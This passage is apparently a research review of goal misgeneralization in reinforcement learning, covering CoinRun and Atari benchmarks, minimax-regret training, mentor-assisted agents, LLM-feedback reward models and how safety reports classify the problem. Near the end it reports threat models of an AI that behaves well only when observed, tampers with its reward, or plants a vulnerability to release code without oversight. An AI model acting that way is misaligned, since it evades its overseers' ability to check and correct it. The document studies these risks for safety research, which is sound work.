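The unmodified Procgen games did become a benchmark. In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested their method with 500 training levels and all the environment settings that Cobbe and colleagues had published five years earlier. *Building2Building* (2026), which introduces a new benchmark, still lists Procgen among the main benchmarks for generalization in reinforcement learning. In the standard CoinRun levels, the coin is still at the far right, so scores on them cannot show which goal an agent has learned.

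Researchers who wanted to study goal misgeneralization itself often built new environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* recreated the maze and the keys and chests as small gridworlds to make levels easier to generate and analyze. It also added a game in which the cheese usually sits on a dish. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* did reuse the original maze. It reports "capability" and "generalization capacity" separately, but it measures capability by the reward in training, which cannot show whether an agent still navigates well in new mazes.

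The table compares test environments from 2024 to 2026.

| Environment | Does the paper use the term? | Does it separate wrong goals from lost skills? |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | Yes | Yes, by also scoring agents on the proxy goal |
| Mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | Yes, by counting episodes in which the agent reaches neither object |
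| Atari games in *HackAtari* | Yes, for shortcut learning | No, it reports game scores |
| Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* | It mainly uses "shortcuts" and "misalignment" | No, it reports changes in game scores |
| Lava gridworld in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* | Yes | No, the agent in its example gets stuck |

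The Atari suite is the most ambitious of these. *HackAtari* started with 50 variations on 16 games, made by overwriting values in a game's memory as it runs. In Pong, for example, the researchers froze the opponent's paddle after it returned the ball. Agents that had averaged 16.0 points in the normal game fell to −12.6, while agents trained on the altered game averaged 18.1. An agent playing at random got −20.1, so the original agents kept some of their skill.

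Other results in the suite have little to do with goal misgeneralization. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a young kangaroo but also earns points for punching monkeys. When the researchers removed the monkeys and other dangers, the score of agents trained on the normal game fell from 1,838 to zero. Agents trained without the dangers also scored zero, so a shortcut learned in the original game cannot be the whole problem. The researchers also object that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue, but this is a criticism of the reward, which gives points for fighting.

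By 2025 the suite had grown to more than 224 variations on over 33 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* argues that a low score on a harder version of a game may only mean that an agent adapts badly. The researchers therefore chose versions they expected people to find no harder. Volunteers practiced 15 games and then played a variation of each, and their scores rose clearly in 13. Even IMPALA, the deep-learning agent that coped best overall, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

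This comparison makes it unlikely that the variations are simply harder, but it doesn't show whether the agents had the wrong goal or just played worse when the screen looked unfamiliar. In one variation of Space Invaders, the protective shields move by one or three pixels, and a lower score there is hard to interpret as pursuit of another goal. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to record what the agents do, as the maze studies did.

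*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains agents whose policies are decision trees that people can read. In its case study on goal misgeneralization, an agent learns to reach a goal square past some lava. Readers can see from the tree that the agent has learned only that layout, which is an advantage over a neural network. But when the goal or the lava moves, the agent "gets stuck", which looks like what Langosco and colleagues would call a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis, repeats the case study and calls goal misgeneralization "well-researched".

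A single standard test would have disadvantages too. The researchers behind the Atari suite warn that agents may overfit to its variations, and *Building2Building* raises the same concern about benchmarks in general. The danger is greater for goal misgeneralization, because the failure depends on a proxy the designer has overlooked. Once researchers know that the coin will move in the test, they can move it during training and get a good score. That score would be little evidence that the method works on proxies nobody has noticed, so a lasting benchmark would probably have to keep some of its changes secret.

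## What training methods were built in response?

Designers who have overlooked a proxy goal need a training method that doesn't require them to know what it is. Since 2023, researchers have tried searching algorithmically for levels that expose a wrong goal, letting the agent ask for help after deployment, and using language to supply information missing from the reward.

### Searching for revealing levels

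Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and five co-authors took the search for a training method furthest in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their main example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, but the mouse could instead learn the proxy goal of reaching the corner.

Let V(π; θ) be the reward that policy π can expect on level θ under the intended goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The policy's regret on that level is how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

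$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is non-separating if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so training on that level doesn't penalize the agent for pursuing the proxy. A level separates the goals (the paper's term is "distinguishing") if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy has regret greater than some constant C on the intended goal. The definition requires only one such policy because policies that are optimal for the proxy can still behave differently. A mouse that reaches an empty corner has achieved the proxy goal, whether it then stays there or goes to find the cheese.

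The researchers model distribution shift as an increase in the share of levels that separate the goals, from a small share α in training to a larger share β in deployment.

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average reward over the training levels, but in practice it stops slightly short of the maximum, within some tolerance ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within this tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly at deployment and loses more than βC under the intended goal.

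Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, that 1% of training levels separate the goals, and that the tolerance is 0.02. A policy that always follows the proxy does as well as any other on 99% of levels and loses at most 1 on each of the rest. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance, so it counts as near-optimal. Now suppose that 95% of deployment levels separate the goals and that the policy loses more than 0.5 on each of them. Its average loss is then more than 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The theorem shows that training could end with this policy, but not how likely that is, because the likelihood depends on inductive biases that the theorem leaves out.

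The proposed alternative is to judge each policy by the levels on which it does worst. An adversary chooses a distribution of levels Λ to make the policy's average regret as high as possible, and training looks for the policy that keeps this worst case as low as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

This objective is called minimax expected regret. In the example, the adversary would choose only separating levels, however rare they were in the original training data. The proxy-following policy would then have a regret of more than 0.5, far above the tolerance of 0.02, and training would have to continue.

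The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective loses at most ε at deployment. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε under any distribution of levels, including the one at deployment. With ε = 0.02, such a policy loses at most 0.02, compared with more than 0.475 for the proxy-following policy.

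The comparison makes minimax regret look somewhat better than it should, because the same tolerance is much harder to meet under that objective. A worst-case shortfall of 0.02 rules out the severe failures in a few levels that an average shortfall of 0.02 allows. The theorem describes the policy that would result if training met this worst-case tolerance, but it does not establish whether any algorithm can meet it.

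The proof also does not use the proxy goal. It would apply equally to an agent that got stuck or fell into pits in rare levels, so a researcher interested only in generalization could have proved the same result. The first theorem does involve the proxy, since it describes a policy that pursues another goal optimally while failing at the intended one.

Choosing levels by regret matters because an adversary that looked for low rewards would choose levels that nobody could solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in the corner maze, where walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese. About 18% of the ordinary, non-separating levels were unsolvable, but in most training runs an adversary that minimized reward filled around 80% of its collection with unsolvable levels. The agents learned almost nothing, even about ordinary mazes. An unsolvable level has zero regret because even the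 best possible policy earns nothing there, so an adversary that maximizes regret does not favor it.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

Designers can use this method without knowing the proxy goal, but they need to be able to produce levels that separate it from the intended goal. This is easy in a simulated maze. A proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests why the requirement is hard to avoid. If no training level separates two goals, and designers know only that training returns some capable agent that behaves optimally in training, that agent may pursue the wrong goal.

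The reward also has to be correct in the levels that separate the two goals. The cheese task meets this condition because touching the cheese earns the same reward wherever it is. In a more open-ended task, such levels may well be strange cases for which the designer never decided what should happen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong there, and suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in those cases. They note that research on spurious correlations in classifiers similarly assumes that labels are correct.

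The simple form of the guarantee also requires the agent to see everything relevant about its level. If two levels look identical but require opposite actions, no policy can be right in both, so some regret is unavoidable and the bound weakens. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could have chosen, so it does not cover the deceptive system in DeepMind's thought experiment if that system can tell real use from anything its designers can simulate.

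### Mazes with rare exceptions

To test how closely existing algorithms approach this ideal, the researchers trained agents in three gridworlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while separating levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of separating levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also ran training with 0% and 100%. They then tested the agents on separating levels.

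The standard method, domain randomization, draws new levels from a fixed generator throughout training. The researchers compared it with two methods of unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm adjusts the training levels to the agent's weaknesses. In both, the adversary is a stored collection of 4,096 levels:

- Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) samples levels from the generator, estimates the agent's regret on each, keeps those with the highest regret and trains the agent only on levels it has kept.
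- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these edits could copy a separating level with variations but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

Both methods require the maximum possible reward for each level, which is usually unknown. The researchers estimated it using the highest reward the agent had earned on that level. For comparison, they also computed the exact maximum, by finding the shortest path to the cheese or by checking 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and chests. The exact maximum stands in for better estimators that may exist in the future.

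| Game | Share of separating levels that domain randomization needed | Results of the regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at shares too low for domain randomization |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL did very well with exact regret, but worse than domain randomization with estimated regret |

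With exact regret, ACCEL was highly robust in all three games whenever the generator produced any share of separating levels above zero, even 1 in 100,000. The collections explain this robustness, because in nearly all cases the adversaries used separating levels much more often than the generator produced them.

The researchers also checked that the failures came from the agents' goals, not from a lack of ability. The agents that failed still did well on ordinary levels. On levels where the intended goal and the learned goal called for different behavior, they reached the empty corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

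Keys and chests is the clearest case where a practical method failed. Chests are scarce in the separating levels, so an agent rarely earns a high reward there by chance. Because regret is estimated from the agent's best past result, the estimate is too low, and the adversary skips the levels that the agent most needs. ACCEL's greater freedom made the results worse, apparently because it followed the bad estimates further than PLR did.

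When there were no separating levels, neither method had any to find. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests succeeded even then. But the researchers wrote those edits knowing which features mattered, so the method was given part of what it is supposed to discover.

Smaller failures also remained. For the corner maze, the team tested agents on 122 versions of a single layout, each with the cheese in a different place. Some agents that did well overall could not handle certain cheese positions, and a single average would have hidden these failures.

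The researchers had to make the dish easier to learn about to produce a clear failure in the dish game. They showed the agent the cheese in one layer of its input and the dish in six identical layers. With only one layer for the dish, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares of separating levels. This result supports the account by Langosco and colleagues, in which the outcome depends on which goal is easier to learn. It also shows that the thresholds in the table depend on how the researchers represented the games to the agent.

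In the dish game, longer training with ordinary domain randomization improved results when 1 in 1,000 levels separated the goals. When the share was lower, even 1.5 billion steps of it did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per run, because they also have to play the levels they evaluate, but the added time was far less than the extra training would have taken.

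The paper applies a method from generalization research to alignment. One co-author, Michael Dennis, had led the 2020 work that introduced regret-based environment design, which its developers promoted as a way to learn from fewer examples and make agents more capable in new environments. Another co-author, Krueger, belonged to the original goal misgeneralization group, so the paper is partly that group's work. The idea of a goal shaped the choice of levels, the first theorem and the decision to measure the proxy reward, but PLR and ACCEL themselves do not refer to goals.

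Abdel Sadek and colleagues also take their motivation from the argument in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* that making a system more capable can worsen the outcome if its goal is wrong. They argue that minimax regret should scale better because progress in AI will also produce adversaries that are better at finding revealing situations. The claim about finding these situations seems plausible, but a stronger adversary would not make the reward in them any more accurate.

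### Asking a mentor

If no training level separates the goals, the agent needs information from outside training to tell them apart. Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent seek it at deployment by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. They trained a "weak" agent on ordinary levels, with the coin at the far right, and an "expert" on levels with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played levels with randomly placed coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

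The difficulty is deciding when to ask. The team first used five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its own actions. In one, the agent asked whenever the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold. They set the thresholds using ordinary training levels, so a designer could use these measures without seeing the new levels. With each of the five, the agent performed better than it did without help, even when it asked rarely, and none of the measures was clearly better than the others.

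But the agent mostly asked too late. It usually ran past the coin and began to ask, repeatedly, only after it reached the wall at the far right. It may have expected the level to end there. The agent can turn back in a game, but one that asked this late in a hospital or a chemistry laboratory, two of the settings Trinh and colleagues have in mind, might already have done harm.

Measuring an agent's uncertainty is a sensible way to detect a lost skill, because an agent that no longer knows how to act should be unsure of its next move. But this method can miss a wrong goal, because an agent that has learned to head for the wall instead of the coin may not be uncertain when it passes the coin.

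The team next tried Deep SVDD, a standard method for detecting anomalies. It learns a compact region that contains the training observations and flags observations far outside it. The method did barely better than the uncertainty measures when applied to the game's images, possibly because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the images, but the researchers found no connection between when this agent asked and when a coin appeared in the middle of the level.

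With the same amount of help, an agent that asked at random did significantly better than agents using any of the five uncertainty measures, and about as well as one using Deep SVDD. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so some came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin. The improvement over no help therefore came mostly or entirely from the expert's knowledge of the goal, rather than the agent's ability to recognize unfamiliar situations.

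On the website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at Berkeley, Trinh and colleagues summarized their answer as "mostly yes", with substantial weaknesses. That is a fair answer to whether help improves performance, but a generous one to whether an agent can tell when it needs help. Controllers that had learned on the test levels when to ask did much better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone, so the other methods had plenty of room to improve.

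None of the four researchers belonged to the group that wrote the ICML paper, but their work came from an established safety center, so it is weak evidence that the idea had spread to mainstream machine learning. They used general tools for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The wrong goal made the test interesting because it explains why an agent might not notice that anything had changed.

The same four researchers later moved from a problem about goals to one that could be stated entirely in terms of capability. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) turned the problem into a general benchmark, with simulated experts, a standard evaluation and several kinds of environment. The agent never meets an expert in training and has to learn when to hand over control. The stated motivation is that agents will face challenges that "exceed their individual capabilities",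 which doesn't describe an agent that could easily have collected the coin.

Theoretical work on asking for help uses the accident framing more explicitly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees in effect try every possible behavior, which is unacceptable if some mistakes are irreparable. They treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and maximize the product of these chances while limiting how often the agent may consult a mentor. They use the product because small risks accumulate. For example, an agent that is 99% safe in each of 100 rounds has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

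The later paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can learn both safely and effectively when it has a mentor and can transfer knowledge between similar situations. These results appeared in mainstream venues, ICML and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In this theory, a catastrophe could result from a wrong goal, a lost skill or ignorance, and the mathematics does not depend on which.

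### Using language to say what was meant

A reward is a single number, and many different tasks can produce the same numbers in training. Giulio Starace's master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), explored whether describing the task in words could reduce this ambiguity. The thesis used BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions. The policy receives an instruction along with its observations, and the demonstrations include "go to the key" and "turn on the light bulb". Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the approach as shifting the agent's inductive bias toward the right goal.

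The idea is attractive because saying "the cheese, wherever it is" is much easier than designing a set of levels that implies it. But the agent also has to learn what the words refer to. If it hears "go to the cheese" only in mazes where the cheese is in the corner, it could learn that the phrase means the corner. Language is most likely to help when the agent has learned the words in more varied situations than the mazes provide, for example from a language model trained on large amounts of text or from other tasks that mention cheese.

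Starace did not publish the thesis as a paper. It shows that someone thought the approach worth trying, but it is weaker evidence that the approach works. The approach does depend on the idea of a goal, because an instruction specifies one.

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, by Houda Nait El Barj of Stanford and Théophile Sautory of Berkeley, used a language model as a supervisor instead. They took the original maze, with its adjustable region for the cheese, and proceeded in four steps:

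1. They trained an agent partway and showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of its behavior, asking how it might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that nobody could tell whether the agent had learned to seek the cheese or its location.
2. They put the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, as the model had suggested, and recorded 158 runs.
3. They asked the model to choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. It tended to favor whichever run came second, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.
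4. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

The reward model gives each run ω a total score R(ω), and training adjusts the scores so that they predict the language model's choices:

$$P(\omega^1 \text{ preferred to } \omega^2) = \frac{e^{R(\omega^1)}}{e^{R(\omega^1)} + e^{R(\omega^2)}}$$

AI companies use the same approach to train chatbots on human preferences. Here it was supposed to produce a reward that penalized the agent for running to the corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

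The method improved performance on fully random mazes for seven region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4, and roughly matched ordinary training at three others. It brought no improvement at size 1, where the cheese never left the corner. The reward model may well have contained the information that cheese matters and corners don't, but the agent finished its training in mazes where the two always coincided, so no run could incur the penalty. A better language model could judge runs more accurately but would not solve this problem.

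Nait El Barj and Sautory say their method avoids explicitly training the agent on out-of-distribution data. That is true of the agent, but the reward model learned from runs in mazes with the cheese anywhere, as in the final test. They acknowledge that the straightforward solution would be to continue training in the more varied mazes. Their method is meant for cases where designers can't change the training environment or can't obtain the true reward in the new one. Like Aligned AI's ACE, it replaces the missing reward with someone's judgment of what the task was, in this case through a prompt telling GPT-4 that the goal was to reach the cheese.

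The supervisor was not very good at the task. It correctly judged 77% of 100 paths, half of which reached the cheese, while guessing would have got about 50%. When it had to solve 50 mazes itself, it solved only five, and each of those needed three moves or fewer. The researchers find this encouraging for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that can do things their supervisors can't. The evidence is modest, because checking a path through a small maze is much easier than checking most of the work people might want from an advanced system.

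Neither researcher belonged to the original group, but their paper begins with the possibility that misaligned AI could disempower humanity, and presents goal misgeneralization as a neglected part of alignment. Of the methods tested in the original environments, theirs relies most directly on the concept of a goal, because the language model has to compare what the agent seems to be pursuing with what its designers wanted.

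### Methods built for other purposes

Some newer methods address goal misgeneralization only in passing. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* presents a method for training agents to reject targets they cannot reach, which does not depend on the concept of a wrong goal.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* likewise uses goal misgeneralization as a test case for its readable policies, which may reveal a wrong rule but do not correct it. In both works, researchers outside the original group treat the failure as an established problem and use it to show the benefits of a technique they had developed for other reasons.

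*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* makes more use of the concept, although it predicts wrong goals rather than preventing them. Researchers have extensively studied how earlier training affects later learning, but usually to see whether an agent retains or transfers its skills. Predicting which of two objects within easy reach an agent will choose also requires a description of its preferences.

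## Did the papers lead accident and robustness researchers to misalignment?

No researcher without earlier publications on alignment is known to have credited the coin experiment or DeepMind's examples for their decision to study misaligned goals. Such testimony would be the best evidence that the papers led accident and robustness researchers to misalignment. A few of the reinforcement learning papers that cite the founding work treat a wrong goal as a separate risk from a lost skill, which is weaker evidence. Some later research agendas also moved the problem from robustness to alignment, but several of the people behind them were already concerned about misalignment.

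### Mistaken beliefs and competent errors

Amodei and colleagues placed distribution shift among the accidents that can happen even when a designer has specified the right objective. In their account, the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs, but it fails because its training data were insufficient or poorly chosen, or because the model was not expressive enough. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an unfamiliar pet with soap. An agent controlling a power grid might wrongly but confidently perceive a shortage in one region and overload the grid. They wanted systems that often perform well in new conditions and can detect when they are performing badly, so that they can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

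Even with perfect beliefs, an agent that had learned to value the end of the level could run past the coin. The 2016 agenda has no heading for this failure, though a footnote discusses something similar. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent delegates tasks to sub-agents and trains them with artificial rewards. Amodei and colleagues remarked that the sub-agents might not serve the top-level agent's real goals, much as people worry that the top-level agent might not serve theirs. Later experiments with a mentor suggested that the CoinRun agent's network never learned to notice the coin. If so, the agent may fit the 2016 scheme better than it first appears to.

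At least one author of the best-known accident agenda, Paul Christiano, had thought about wrong goals before the coin experiment, though the agenda does not discuss them. Its authors set aside extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, which they thought unnecessary to the case for studying accidents and likely to make discussion speculative and imprecise. According to Langosco and colleagues, Christiano was writing about related concerns outside academic journals in the same year. In 2018 he distinguished "benign" failures of generalization, in which an agent stops behaving capably, from "malign" ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* credits him with this distinction. The coin experiment illustrated nearly the same one three years later.

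*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) was the first major agenda to mention the experiment. It appeared in September 2021, four months after the preprint, and divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which concerns the wider setting where people use AI. Two of its four authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on the 2016 agenda, and Schulman had helped create CoinRun.

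"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" cites the preprint under robustness. It suggests that researchers could look beyond classifiers to "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. The example preserves the distinction between skills and goals, but it takes up one sentence in a discussion of rare events such as stock market crashes and oddly placed stop signs. The paper does not explain why a competent error might be worse than an incompetent one.

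Hendrycks and colleagues present a similar idea in their chapter on alignment. When a system breaks an objective into smaller goals, those goals can start to steer its actions, so the written objective is "not necessarily the objective that the system operationally pursues". They cited Hubinger's 2019 paper on learned optimization for this, but not the coin experiment, even though Hubinger had advised the people who ran it. They had classified the paper under both alignment and robustness, but the experiment only under robustness.

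### From robustness to loss of control

Later agendas separated robustness from alignment more sharply. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) makes robustness part of its second problem and harmful emergent goals its third. It lists the same four approaches as Hendrycks and colleagues, but discusses three of them under the second problem and moves alignment to the third. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also treats alignment as a matter of an AI system's goals and robustness as a separate concern. But it describes the 2016 accident agenda as focusing on both, which suggests that a problem can be labelled "alignment" years later without anyone having changed their mind about it.

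The most official treatment came in January 2025 with the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of evidence for policymakers chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The report covers goal misgeneralization under "loss of control", which means scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. It treats reward misspecification as one of the main causes of misalignment and points to many observed cases. By contrast, it finds "little evidence" that goal misgeneralization is currently a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI, although misgeneralization may explain why users can manipulate chatbots into complying with harmful requests.

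The report also leaves open whether the problem will get easier or harder to address. More feedback and more varied examples have typically reduced generalization failures, as a robustness researcher would expect. But a system that can tell when it is being observed could learn to behave well only then. The report compares this to a dog that learns to stay off the sofa only when its owner is home. More varied training would not obviously help, because the owner is present in every training example. The report adds that the available evidence does little to show how likely this is.

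A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) again used the coin game to explain how misalignment can arise. It discussed the game under loss of control and covered invented facts, bad medical answers and agents that fail at their tasks in a separate section on reliability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, also lists assessing loss-of-control risk separately from developing reliable systems.

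| Document | Where it puts unreliable behavior | Where it puts wrongly learned goals |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Accidents under a correct objective | No heading |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Robustness | The experiment under robustness, the theory under both robustness and alignment |
| *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, 2024 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
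| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Reliability challenges | Loss of control |

In 2021 Koch and colleagues complained that discussion of these failures as a distinct class was missing. By 2025 governments could read about them as a distinct class. Both international reports explain that the agent ignored the coin and went to the coin's old location, but they omit the detail that made the experiment distinctive, which is that the agent still got past the obstacles on the way. A reader could easily think the agent had memorized a spot on the screen. In its discussion of remedies, the 2026 report does mention research on agents that keep their capabilities while pursuing unintended goals. Its other suggestions are much the same as what robustness researchers already used, including more varied training environments and monitoring for anomalies.

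It is also unclear how much the founding papers contributed to the new heading. Different teams wrote the 2021 agenda and the 2025 report, so the change may reflect who categorized the research. Sören Mindermann, the 2025 report's second-named author, had co-written the argument about misalignment that ICLR accepted in 2024. The report's use of the coin experiment therefore shows that alignment researchers gained influence over official documents, not that robustness researchers came to share their concerns.

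Some recent work tries to reconnect robustness research with AI safety. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* describes two ways the fields can benefit each other. A method for handling one cause of distribution shift may achieve a particular safety aim, and when a problem in one field has the same definition as a problem in the other, researchers in either field can adapt the other's methods. Robustness researchers could then play a larger role in safety without having to think about what goal a system has learned.

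### Who moved between the fields?

David Krueger was interested in both OOD generalization and misalignment before he joined the coin project, so the project cannot have led him from one to the other. His earlier work on OOD generalization makes him the easiest person to mistake for a convert. But besides the 2018 paper on reward modeling, he had written a research agenda on "human existential safety" with Andrew Critch in 2020. That year he also led a paper on a problem that involves both distribution shift and incentives: learning systems can have hidden incentives to change the data they will later receive, as a recommender system might by changing what its users like.

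Michael Dennis, who led the 2020 work on regret-based environment design and later co-wrote *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, had done safety-related work before the coin experiment. In 2020 he and several colleagues, including Stuart Russell, a prominent advocate of alignment research, published a study of agents trained to exploit other agents' weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues cited that study in their alignment chapter, which discusses how an optimizer could exploit errors in a learned measure of what people want. Dennis's case shows that a generalization method was put to a new use, but not that goal misgeneralization introduced him to safety research.

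Robert Kirk, who led the survey of generalization in reinforcement learning, knew about the distinction between goals and skills from drafts by Langosco and colleagues. But the survey shows no sign that the distinction changed how Kirk organized the field.

Dan Hendrycks, who also commented on the drafts, was the kind of researcher the group wanted to reach. He had built standard tests of how well classifiers perform on corrupted images and unfamiliar inputs, and he helped organize the robustness workshop where the group presented its poster. But by 2021 he had also published on teaching AI systems human values. He was evidently already interested in alignment when the coin agent appeared, which may be why he was quick to include the agent in an agenda.

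Mohamad Danesh, a specialist in detecting unfamiliar conditions, comes closest to the path the original group hoped for. Hendrycks and colleagues cited his 2021 paper with Alan Fern, on detecting when an environment has started to behave differently, as an example of a newer setting for anomaly detection. In 2024 he took up a problem about goals, as one of the four researchers who tested whether a CoinRun agent could tell when to ask a mentor for help. However, that work took place at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where misalignment was already a central concern, so the setting may have influenced him as much as the founding papers did. In 2025 he led a follow-up that described the problem in terms of capabilities again.

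In *Alignment Reading Group*, an undated notice to an AI mailing list at Oregon State University, Quintin Pope announced a discussion of the preprint under its 2021 title. He invited "anyone interested in the reliability and safety of current reinforcement learning systems", which describes the intended audience well. The list shows no replies and there is no record of who came. Discussions like this could have changed someone's mind without producing a citation.

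### How Bengio and Dragan use the idea

Bengio is the most prominent person from outside the original alignment community to use the coin experiment. He had worked on deep learning for decades before he began writing about rogue AI in 2023. He had some earlier contact with AI safety policy, since he and Krueger co-wrote a 2020 report, with many others, on how AI developers could make verifiable claims.

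In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and twelve co-authors argue that training by reward can produce a misaligned agent in two ways. Designers may specify the wrong goal, which a capable agent will then pursue. Even if they specify the goal perfectly, the agent may learn a different one, as the CoinRun agent did. Solving the first problem would therefore not make such agents safe. Because deployment always differs somewhat from training, Bengio and his co-authors conclude that failures of the second kind are "not unlikely".

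That last step does not follow, because although differences between training and deployment are inevitable, most of them do not separate the intended goal from the one the agent has learned. A new level, for example, did not separate them unless the coin was moved from its usual place. Langosco and colleagues more carefully said that the conditions they identified do not guarantee the failure. The estimate is also more pessimistic in tone than the international report that Bengio chaired in the same year, but the two are compatible because the report describes current general-purpose systems and the paper is mainly about future ones.

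Bengio and his co-authors also extend the concept by suggesting that reward tampering, in which a system takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. This makes sense if the system has learned to pursue the reward signal itself, since that goal leads it to do the task until tampering becomes possible. But Langosco and colleagues identify goal misgeneralization partly by a low reward in the new situation, and a successful tamperer would record a very high one. An experimenter would therefore need a second measure of success that the system could not alter.

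The coin example takes up one paragraph of a long paper, and the authors call it a "well-known toy example". Most of their argument relies on reward misspecification, the usefulness of power and self-preservation for many goals, and reports of deception by language models. Without the coin example, they would lose a clear illustration, but their conclusion would not change much.

They propose to avoid training an agent with goals. Their "Scientist AI" would instead explain observations and estimate probabilities. Its training objective would have a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. In CoinRun, by contrast, at least two goals earned the same reward during training. Robustness research would remain important even if this plan worked, because a real network trained on limited data might not generalize well enough to come close to the best solution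 in unfamiliar conditions.

Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind distinguishes accidents from misalignment. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), an October 2024 talk about explaining AI risks to people who may be skeptical, described four kinds of threat: misuse, systemic risks, accidents and "optimized misalignment". An accident happens when people let an AI system make consequential decisions and it unintentionally causes harm. Optimized misalignment requires a system that has a bad goal and can pursue it coherently in new situations.

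Her main example is a model that writes software. People reward it when its code passes their checks and goes into use, so it learns to get code into use, which is not quite what they wanted. Later they give it more permissions and stop checking every change. The best way to achieve its goal is now to plant a vulnerability that will let it release code without oversight, which would not have been useful under the old conditions.

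This is close to goal misgeneralization, but Dragan does not use the term, and she emphasizes a different cause. The reward in her example was flawed from the start because the people giving feedback missed subtle faults in the code. Another of her examples is harder to classify. A robot never encounters lava in training, so its learned reward does not capture whether lava is bad, and it later finds lava on the shortest path to its goal. The feedback was correct about everything it covered. Depending on how strictly one defines the terms, this could be an incomplete reward or a goal that failed to generalize.

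Dragan's account of when to worry departs most clearly from the accident framing. She thinks imperfect goals do limited damage today partly because models are not very good at pursuing them outside familiar conditions. Accident researchers want to fix that weakness, but Dragan thinks fixing it could lead to the most serious risks if the goal is still wrong. When an audience member asked about shortcuts and spurious correlations in the data used to learn rewards, she agreed that they were central and said the danger comes from combining them with a system that is good at optimizing. She suggested keeping models uncertain about what people want, which should help with spurious correlations but not with consistently biased feedback.

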